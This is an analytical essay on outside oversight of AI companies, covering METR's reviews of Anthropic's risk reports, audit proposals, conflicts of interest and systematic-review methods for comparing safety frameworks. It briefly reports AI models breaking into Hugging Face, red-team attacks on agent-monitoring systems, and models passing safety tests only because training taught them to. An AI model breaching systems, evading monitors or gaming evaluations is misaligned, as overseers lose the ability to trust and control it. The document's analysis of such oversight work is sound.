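METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But METR agreed mainly because of the first claim in Anthropic's argument, that the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. The first claim weakens as models become more capable, whereas good alignment or safeguards might last longer. A policymaker who read only that METR agreed the risk was low would not know how soon that judgment could become outdated.

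Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A likelihood ratio shows why this criticism is serious. Suppose the methods would yield a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is higher. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so a reader who was already 80% confident that the risk was low could become only about 83% confident. These percentages are invented, but any method that rarely detects high risk will give a similarly small increase.

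After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even a careful reader of the public report would have overrated the monitoring.

METR's earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using some of Anthropic's non-public evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as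 a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In this case, a reader who judged Anthropic by its report would have overestimated the risk.

### METR's access, money and friends

METR is more independent of Anthropic than Anthropic's staff are, but Anthropic still had the right to redact any part of the October review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions during its review of the text. This is reassuring about the published review, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would have treated a more damaging one. Authors who know about a veto may also soften a draft before the company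 sees it.

The terms changed that month, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of their risk analyses.

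Anthropic kept a right to redact, and used it on METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, published on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible for a company in a race, but outsiders cannot test it. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

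For its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have reached the second conclusion from the public report alone.

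METR depends on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free access and computing credits. Donors who worry about AI would probably not object to alarming findings. METR's closest ties to the companies are personal. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

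Gyges is right that METR has little authority over Anthropic. It can publish a criticism, but it can't fine Anthropic or delay a model, and it could lose its access. The argument about independence is a weaker reason to dismiss METR's findings. An evaluator that wanted above all to please its host would not have called the host's evidence far from adequate, or said that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all four reviews, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement. It came closest to disagreeing in the May review, where it described what would have led it to do so.

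### Proposals for audits

Governments and researchers would like outside checks that rest on more than a company's invitation. Brundage and colleagues define an audit of a leading AI company as a check on its claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. Auditors would compare the company's conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside a developer's systems before any customer uses it.

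Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and reaches conclusions mostly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and also examines risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and, for the leading developers, a move to the second soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

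These labels would help readers because "METR reviewed the report" could describe a few people reading one document or a team spending months inside the company, and those reviews deserve very different amounts of trust. Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true, for example because the company has changed its model.

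*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) focuses on evaluators who work inside the company, as inspectors do in banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. There have been two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

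The table compares the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend with those of METR's last two engagements at Anthropic.

| Term | METR's October review | METR's November assessment | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal Risk Report only | A private version of the report and extensive other data | The same as staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Company's control over the text | Veto and redaction; it used neither | Redaction of non-public information; it removed most of the most informative evidence | A narrow right to redact sensitive information |
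| Disclosure of redactions | METR stated that there were none | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | Whether they matter to the conclusions |
| Frequency | One report | One assessment | Continuous access, with a detailed public report at least every quarter |

The recommended evaluators would also know to take a serious concern first to a named senior employee, and then to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, Charnock and colleagues think the worst cases should eventually go to a government body.

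The proposals for audits and for embedded assessments agree on a lot, but they share four authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

#### Who pays and who chooses

At present, the company usually decides both. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the body that pays from the body that evaluates, and discuss an intermediary fund that would not burden taxpayers. Brundage and colleagues also call for alternatives to payment by the audited company. They recommend accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors.

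New laws have so far left companies much of the choice over who evaluates them. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, so the company will still choose the auditor and presumably pay for the audit. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets a state agency officially recognise evaluators, but developers don't have to use them. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a federal bill that would require an assessment by a licensed body every six months.

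*Rotation* is another way to keep auditors from growing too close to a client. In financial auditing, American law requires the lead partner to step down after five years, and EU law generally requires large listed companies to change firms after ten. For AI, rotating individuals would be easier than rotating firms, because an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems and few organisations could take over the work. A company could also use several evaluators at once, so that none becomes indispensable. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

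Anthropic states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but this rule, like the similar one in AEF-1, does not cover other kinds of dependence. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and Accenture partnered to create a full evaluation practice. A reader would want to know how much of that practice's income comes from Anthropic before relying on its findings.

### Objections to audits

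Companies worry about their secrets, because evaluators who work on site will see more than they need to, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, control what they take out and restrict where they work next. They also argue that sensitive systems are safer when evaluators examine them on site than when they connect remotely. These measures address theft better than publication, which was the problem in November. Brundage and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to give the full report to the board and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Someone outside management could then check whether a redaction protected a secret or only spared the company embarrassment.

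A company may also fear that evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit. Clear rules on publication and on legal demands for documents would reduce this fear, but they can't remove it without making the audit useless.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, though staff who work with evaluators have less time for other work, including safety work. Standard contracts and a permanent contact person would help. The Anthropic trial suggests that even a small assessment can be worth the effort, given what one person found in three weeks.

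The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Strict rules against past jobs, friendships and shared offices would exclude many of the people who understand these systems. Loose rules would produce the situation Gyges describes. Accreditation might attract new firms, but a rushed expansion could turn audits into box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. It seems better to use experts with conflicts of interest and publish their ties and terms than to wait for a profession that may take years to develop.

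Cotra, who works for METR, raises the more basic objection that auditors need precise claims to check, and AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well only because training taught it to pass the test. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers have to trust its judgement, and it could be too friendly to the company without their noticing.

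This argument is convincing for claims such as "unknown misalignment is very unlikely", but much less so for ordinary promises. An auditor does not need a mature science to find out whether a filter was switched on, whether the company tested a model before release, or whether anyone read the monitoring alerts. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers was the kind of failure an auditor could find with such checks.

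Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedded evaluators will make it normal for companies to set the terms of their own oversight. This could happen if governments treat the current arrangements as sufficient. But those arrangements have given the public findings it would not otherwise have had. Legislators can copy the useful parts while taking away companies' power to end such arrangements.

### The White House deadlines

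The most immediate test of these ideas is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

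Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may agree on the scope of the work without knowing what the auditors should check. Six large companies will also be looking for auditors in the same few weeks, and audit teams can be small. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, has six people. Some companies may turn to big consulting firms, which have more staff but less experience testing advanced models.

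A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that gives its auditor little access and no right to publish. When companies announce their auditors, readers should check what each auditor may see, who can end the contract, and whether the company can block the report or remove parts of it. If a company doesn't publish these terms, its claim to have an outside auditor deserves about as much weight as xAI's assurance that it had tested Grok 4.

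## Applying systematic-review methods to AI governance documents

A policymaker comparing two companies' safety frameworks may end up with two long policies, several scorecards that disagree, some news reports and perhaps a redacted audit. Medical reviewers have a procedure for drawing conclusions from such mixed evidence, and most of it also works for policies. The biggest difference is that a company can rewrite its policy at any time, whereas the results of a finished trial don't change.

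Meta and Google DeepMind make a good test case because the scorecards differ on them. The question is whether Meta's framework commits it to more than Google DeepMind's does.

Health researchers have also built tools for particular parts of a review. They did not design these tools for AI policies, so the last column of the table is a judgement about how well each one would transfer.

| Tool | Purpose | Use with AI policies |
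|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | Reporting what a review did and found | Transfers almost unchanged |
| ROB-ME | Judging whether missing results have biased a synthesis | Works where a law or promise shows what should exist |
| AGREE II | Judging how well the authors of a guideline developed it | Suits proposed standards better than company policies |
| SWiM | Reporting a synthesis that doesn't pool results | Useful for scores, but not for the text of policies |
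| GRADE | Rating the certainty of a body of evidence | The reasons for doubt transfer, but applying them takes more judgement |
| AMSTAR 2 | Judging how well reviewers carried out a review of treatments | Most items transfer |
| ROBIS | Judging the risk of bias in a review | Transfers well, but has no domain for conflicts of interest |

### The question, the protocol and the team

Medical reviewers usually define their question by the patients, treatment, comparison group and outcome. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) suggests adding a timeframe where it matters, which it always does for policies.

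A review of documents needs a narrower question than "Which company is safer?", such as "In the versions in force on a given date, which framework contains firmer commitments on identifying risks, measuring them, protecting against them and governing decisions?" The reviewers then need a rule for "firmer". They might call a commitment firm if the company says it will take a specific action in circumstances an outsider could recognise, and conditional if the text uses "may" or leaves the matter to the company's judgement. Answering separately for each topic is better than counting commitments, because ten commitments about documentation shouldn't outweigh one about halting development.

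The reviewers also have to decide which documents count. Google, unlike Meta, has signed the EU Code of Practice, but the obligations it accepted come from the Code, not from Google DeepMind's framework. Including those obligations could decide the result, so the reviewers should choose the documents before they start reading.

Reviewers record these decisions in a *protocol* and register it publicly, with a date. *ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) points out that without such a document an assessor can hardly tell whether the reviewers chose their criteria before or after seeing the evidence. Registration protects less well here than in medicine, because anyone qualified to compare the two frameworks has probably read them already and could register criteria that they know will favour one company. The protocol should therefore list what each team member has read and any ratings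 they have published. It would also help to take the list of topics from a standard older than both frameworks.

Cochrane has strict rules about who may be on the team, which Macbeth, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content*, set out:

- A company with a financial interest in the topic cannot fund the review, and no other funder may interfere with its design, conduct or publication.
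- Nobody can be an author who owns such a company, holds a relevant patent, or has worked for such a company in the 36 months before the authors registered the review's title.
- People with lesser financial ties, such as consultancy fees or shares, can make up at most a third of the authors and cannot be first or last author. Cochrane had previously required only that more than half of the authors be free of conflicts.
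- Anyone who worked on a study that might qualify for the review cannot set the inclusion criteria, and cannot extract data from that study or appraise it.
- Authors must declare non-financial interests, but these don't exclude anyone.

Applied to AI, these rules would keep recent employees of Meta, Google or their competitors off the review team. SaferAI's staff could join but could not appraise SaferAI's own scorecard, but someone who campaigns against both Meta and Google could lead the review after declaring that campaigning. The rules would fit AI better if they also treated writing a standard like running a trial, so that its author could not judge how well it works, and counted free computing credits as payments.

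### Finding documents and recording what is missing

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that a review should report, including the full search terms for every database and website and the date each was last searched. The websites matter more for policies, because a search of academic databases will find papers about safety frameworks but probably not the frameworks themselves, which are on company sites, in regulators' files and in web archives. Reviewers should save a copy of every document with its version number, publication date and download date, because the page may have changed by the time someone checks it.

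Medical reviewers often include only peer-reviewed studies, which would exclude the frameworks themselves. A better rule here would include each company's official framework and any assessment that publishes its criteria and the documents it used. News reports can help reviewers find documents but should not count as separate evidence. Page and colleagues also want reviewers to cite documents that seemed to qualify but did not, and to explain why they were excluded, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient scorecard.

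Page and colleagues distinguish a *study*, meaning one investigation, from the *reports* that describe it. For AI scorecards, this means that SaferAI's paper, an indicator sheet that reprints its scores, and a newspaper article about them are three reports of one study and should count once.

The reviewers should also log documents they expected to find but couldn't. *Investigation of Risk Of Bias due to Unreported and SelecTively included results* describes a method they can adapt, called ROB-ME (Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence). Reviewers using it compare what researchers planned with what they reported, consider whether whole studies may be missing, and rate the risk of bias as low, high or "some concerns". AI companies rarely publish a plan of their tests, but laws and company promises show which documents to expect. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a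 framework, and several companies promised one at the Seoul summit. For each missing document, the log should give the reason for expecting it, where and when the reviewers looked, and whether the company never published it, withdrew it or keeps it confidential.

In a review of what companies have publicly promised, a missing policy is a finding, because it means the company has made no such promise. It is missing data, like a missing trial, when the review is about what companies do.

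### Extracting and appraising the evidence

Two people should extract the evidence separately and compare their results before discussing them. Separate extraction matters even more for policies than for drug trials, because the extractors have to interpret sentences, such as Google DeepMind's reference to an "appropriate governance function", instead of mostly copying numbers. Each copies the exact passage and any conditions attached to it, then codes it as firm, conditional or absent. They should publish how often they agreed. A colleague could also replace the companies' names with letters before the coding, as Heres and colleagues did with drug names. This won't always hide the company, but it may reduce the effect of its reputation.

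The extraction form needs a column for the interests behind each source. Medical reviewers often leave this out. Benea, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials*, examined 29 meta-analyses in leading journals. Thirteen reported who had funded the trials, up from two of 29 in 2009, but only two reported the trial authors' financial conflicts, and none reported whether those authors worked in industry.

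Appraisal is the step of a systematic review that changes most for AI governance documents. When reviewers appraise a drug trial, they ask whether a fault in the trial could have distorted its evidence about the drug. A safety framework is itself the thing under review, and it is the best possible evidence of what the company has promised. Scorecards that rate frameworks are closer to trials, so reviewers can ask the usual questions about them, such as who chose the criteria and whether anyone checked the scoring.

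AGREE II's domain on editorial independence could make it a poor tool for comparing AI safety frameworks, even though it is designed for documents that recommend what people should do. *Evaluation of clinical practice guidelines* explains that appraisers rate 23 items, grouped into six domains, from 1 to 7. The editorial independence domain concerns whether competing interests unduly influenced the recommendations. A company that writes rules for itself is unlikely to score well on this, so the domain would not help to distinguish Meta's framework from Google DeepMind's. It could still weigh heavily in the overall judgement, because a survey of guideline users, *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II*, found that the items on editorial independence and rigour of development had the strongest influence on overall judgements.

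Medical appraisers have had a similar problem. *A critical appraisal of the quality of adult musculoskeletal ultrasound guidelines* gave mediocre ratings to several documents that mostly explain how to carry out a scan, and acknowledges that some domains may not be relevant to them. AGREE II would be more useful for standards presented as representing a whole field, such as AEF-1 or SaferAI's criteria. Appraisers could ask who took part, what evidence they used and whether anyone with a stake made the final decisions.

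### Synthesis and certainty

Reviewers of policies can rarely do a meta-analysis. They can't sensibly average SaferAI's 21% for Meta with the Future of Life Institute's C-, because the two scales measure different things. *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* (Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 32% of systematic reviews of health interventions don't pool their results either. It lists nine items that such reviews should report, including how the reviewers grouped the studies, why they prioritised some results and the limits of their method.

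One method they cover is counting how many results point in each direction. They warn that the count can only show whether there is any evidence of an effect, not how large it is. Three scorecards that each put a company ahead by one point would count the same as three that each put it ahead by 30.

SWiM is for numerical results and does not cover the synthesis of qualitative data. For the frameworks themselves, the simplest approach is to put the two companies' passages on each topic side by side, with the extractors' codes. Readers can then see which judgements they disagree with.

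The last step is to rate certainty on GRADE's four levels. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the wording for each. With high certainty, a reviewer writes that a treatment "reduces" a risk. With moderate certainty it "probably" does, with low certainty it "may", and with very low certainty the effects are "very uncertain". The same wording would suit a claim about a policy.

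GRADE's five reasons for doubt also have equivalents for policies:

- *Risk of bias:* the scorers knew which company they were scoring, or applied a standard that they had written.
- *Inconsistency:* different assessments favour different companies.
- *Indirectness:* an assessment covers an old version, or a broader subject than the question.
- *Imprecision:* the gap is smaller than the amount by which scores change when someone rescores the same document.
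- *Publication bias:* the log shows that relevant documents or ratings are missing.

Reviewers should rate their certainty in each claim separately, since they can be sure what one sentence in a policy says and very unsure which policy is better. They should also separate how certain they are from what they recommend. *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* explains that in GRADE, a weak recommendation may mean that the right choice depends on the patient's values. Two legislators could likewise agree on what both frameworks contain and still prefer different ones, because one cares most about cyberattacks and the other about who can stop a release.

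### Two published reviews

Before starting a review, a policymaker should check whether a good one already exists. AMSTAR 2 has 16 questions for judging a review's quality, including one about who funded the included studies and another about the reviewers' interests. Shea and colleagues treat seven areas as critical, among them the protocol, the search and the reasons for excluding studies. One critical flaw lowers confidence in the review to "low", and more than one lowers it to "critically low". Users can choose different critical areas if they do so in advance. For reviews of AI policies, it would make sense to add the reviewers' interests, which are not among the standard seven.

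ROBIS's four domains cover a review's eligibility criteria, search and selection, data collection and appraisal, and synthesis. It is easier to adapt because Whiting and colleagues tried to keep its structure generic. Its developers discussed including conflicts of interest, but no domain covers them. In an early trial, two people agreed on 26 of 40 ratings, and most of their disagreements arose because one chose "unclear". Policymakers should therefore have two people apply either tool.

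*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) reviews 130 studies on AI governance. The review looks strong in form, with a registered protocol, searches of five databases, a PRISMA checklist and near-perfect reported agreement between reviewers. But its record counts are inconsistent. The table of searches shows 589 records, or 518 without duplicates, while the text gives 4,286, or 2,914 without duplicates. In the text, 518 is the number of reports left after title and abstract screening.

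They also give two explanations for the 388 exclusions. In one passage, all 388 studies were excluded for reasons such as a lack of empirical validation or peer review. In another, the 388 consist of 286 studies of moderate quality and 102 of low quality. Both can be true only if the studies that failed on content were exactly the ones rated moderate or low. These may be clerical errors, and the supplementary files might resolve them. Until they are resolved, two critical areas, the search and the exclusions, remain in doubt, so "critically low" is a fair rating.

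*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety. Its protocol is available only on request, which is a critical weakness under AMSTAR 2, and independent duplicate screening is left to future updates. Ulurmak and Kurban acknowledge that their confidence labels are not formal certainty grades. An AMSTAR 2 rating of "low" seems about right. Yet their figures are consistent, and they handle company documents sensibly. They keep model cards and policies separate from the research studies. They treat a company's account of its tests as authoritative about what the company says it did, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than others.

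Both teams also propose their own framework. Amin and colleagues sorted their evidence under the four "pillars" of theirs, which makes the evidence more likely to seem to support those pillars. This can happen even when an author has no commercial interest.

Neither review can settle the question about Meta and Google DeepMind. Amin and colleagues excluded corporate documents, and Ulurmak and Kurban studied how well evaluations measure what they are meant to measure.

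### Language models as screeners and extractors

Language models can now do much of a reviewer's reading. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, describe a review of opioid policies in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles, leaving 1,738 for people to assess. A check found no wrongly excluded articles, with an upper confidence limit of 5%. If that 5% is a share of the excluded articles, as many as 2,087 of them could have been relevant, which is more than GPT-4 kept.

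Reviewers still need to test the model they use on their own kind of document, even though models available at the end of 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4 and probably make fewer mistakes. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on automating reviews. Of the 118 papers on language models whose overall verdict was purely positive, 52% reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance its task required. Among papers since 2023 that used ready-made software, 38% reported no evaluation.

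When models summarise policies, the most worrying error is overgeneralisation. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which models' summaries of scientific work were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to contain overly broad claims. The same error in a summary of a framework could turn "may pause development" into "pauses development", erasing the distinction that the reviewers are trying to measure.

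The model's developer may also have a stake. A reviewer who asks Google's Gemini to compare Google DeepMind's framework with Meta's is using a product of one of the two companies. The research on self-preference tested how models grade their own answers, not their makers' policies, so it doesn't show whether Gemini would favor Google DeepMind's framework. Using a rival's model may not solve the problem. It would be safer to run models from several companies and have people read every passage on which the models disagree, plus a sample of the rest.

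Moghaddam and Alipour want the protocol to include an appendix on the use of AI in the review, covering the model and version, the prompts, how the team will validate the output, and who can overrule it. To compare two frameworks, people can read both documents and use a model to look for passages they missed. Automatic screening is more useful for a search that returns thousands of documents.

### Meta and Google DeepMind, worked through

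A full review would start with two people coding the current frameworks. The published comparisons support only a provisional answer, but they are what most policymakers have. The table lists each comparison with its authors' interests.

| Source | What it covers | Author's interest | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's paper | Explicit commitments in the 2025 frameworks | Promotes its own standard | The main study |
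| Future of Life Institute's indicator sheets, July 2025 | Earlier scores on SaferAI's criteria | Campaigns on AI risk; the criteria are SaferAI's | Part of the same study; useful for checking whether scores are stable |
| Future of Life Institute's grades, winter 2025 and summer 2026 | Frameworks, with later documents in the summer edition | Campaigns on AI risk | Partly separate: its own graders, but SaferAI's indicators and evidence |
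| AI Lab Watch | Many safety practices, up to September 2025 | Its author's reputation as a rater | Leave out, because it answers a broader question |

None of these interests clearly favours one company over the other. A campaigner might want both to score badly, but that would not change which one ranks higher. SaferAI's criteria give higher scores for explicit wording, which helps Meta. This would bias a comparison of overall safety, but here the reviewers want to measure something close to explicit wording.

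After removing the double counting, the reviewers have one study of commitments and one partly separate set of grades. Version differences are also a problem, because the institute's summer graders read later documents than SaferAI did. The reviewers should log SaferAI's updated ratings from July 2026 as missing evidence until they obtain them. They should also check both companies' websites for newer frameworks.

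SaferAI's total score puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Counting which company leads on each of the four dimensions would favor Meta three to one, since Google DeepMind leads only on protections, by seven points. But Meta's score for identifying risks had changed by ten points with no apparent change to its framework, so its one-point lead on that dimension is not meaningful, and even the larger gaps could come from the scoring. Most of Meta's lead on governance comes from Google DeepMind's vaguer wording about its three safety councils.

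The institute's graders preferred Google DeepMind's framework in both editions, even in the winter, when the documents were closer in date to SaferAI's. A difference in versions is therefore unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

| Claim | Certainty | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is less specific than its predecessor about who reviews safety decisions | High | The change is in the wording, and anyone with both texts can check it |
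| In the 2025 versions, Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models | Moderate | SaferAI published its quotations and reasons, but it is the only team to have scored this in detail and gives no figure for agreement between scorers |
| In the 2025 versions, Google DeepMind committed to more on protections | Low | One team found a seven-point gap, and another score moved by more than that without a change in policy |
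| Meta's current framework commits it to more overall | Very low | The assessments disagree, the gap is one point, the main study covers old versions, and the July 2026 scores are missing |

A policymaker could responsibly say:

In 2025, Meta's framework probably committed the company to more on modelling risks and monitoring models after release than Google DeepMind's did. Google DeepMind's may have committed it to more on protections. It is very uncertain which company's current framework commits it to more overall, and these comparisons do not show which company manages risk better.

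It would be wrong to shorten this to "Meta has the stronger framework" or to "the two are equally strong". The frameworks could differ a great deal in ways that the scorecards measure badly. The high-certainty finding is narrow, but a regulator could act on it by asking Google DeepMind whether its three councils still review safety decisions.

### Whether checklists reward form

A checklist can give a good document a low score. *Quality of guidelines for infection management in sepsis* describes two guidelines whose content the appraisers considered excellent. Both scored low on AGREE II because the writing was not standardised and their authors had not documented funding or conflicts of interest. A worse document can also meet more of the formal requirements, as Amin and colleagues do compared with Ulurmak and Kurban, despite having more serious problems.

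The objection is a good reason not to add up the items. Shea and colleagues and Whiting and colleagues both advise against an overall score because it can hide a serious flaw behind many small successes. The objection is also a reason to do some checks that no author can satisfy by ticking a box, such as recalculating the totals and comparing a sample of quotations with the original documents. Form still matters, though. The sepsis guidelines may well have been excellent, but readers without the appraisers' expertise could not tell whether a sponsor had influenced them.

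### Whether the conflict rules lose expertise

With so few experts available, excluding everyone who has a tie could produce a team that doesn't notice when a threshold is meaningless. Cochrane calls specialist knowledge an important part of a review team in its explanation of the rules, reproduced in *Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy*. It worries about a team made up entirely of specialists who have published widely on a treatment, but also that a team with no specialists might miss something that matters to patients.

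The rules allow people with industry expertise to contribute. Two members of a six-person team could have shares in an AI company or consult for one, as long as neither was first or last author. People barred from authorship can also help. For example, Meta and Google DeepMind could comment on the draft protocol and correct factual errors in the extracted passages. The reviewers would still make the decisions, and could publish the comments with their replies.

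Applying the rules strictly might still be impractical for AI. If a team can't find enough unconflicted authors, it would do better to relax the two-thirds requirement than to let authors appraise their own work. Having a conflicted expert score someone else's standard is a smaller problem than having the standard misunderstood by a team with no conflicts.

### Rapid and continually updated reviews

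Full reviews can take longer than the few months between revisions of a framework. A *rapid review* saves time by leaving out some of the usual steps. Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Toward Effective AI Governance* to review earlier reviews of AI governance. They searched two digital libraries, found 55 articles and included nine. Only one author screened the articles and extracted the data.

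One of the review's shortcuts was to search only for peer-reviewed articles from 2020 to 2024, so it missed anything published elsewhere or in the months before the search in spring 2025. A second person extracting the data might have noticed that the abstract names transparency and accountability as the most common principles, while the results put transparency and privacy first, with accountability behind fairness.

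A rapid review of two frameworks can save time more safely by covering fewer topics than by dropping the second extractor. With only a few documents to read, the work might take days rather than the months a large medical review needs.

The other answer is a *living review*, which reviewers keep up to date under one protocol. PRISMA covers these too, although Page and colleagues note that they may raise additional considerations. The method suits policies because most of their text usually stays the same between versions. When a company publishes a new version of its framework, reviewers can compare it with the old one, have two people code the changed passages, and revise only the ratings that depend on them. Given California's 30-day deadline for publishing material changes, reviewers who check monthly should not fall far behind. Each conclusion should give the dates of the versions it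 covers and a date after which readers should no longer rely on it.

The protocol also needs to specify which events will trigger an update, such as a new framework, a new scorecard or a court ruling. Otherwise, an author with a stake could update the review within days when a company weakens its policy but take months when the company improves it.
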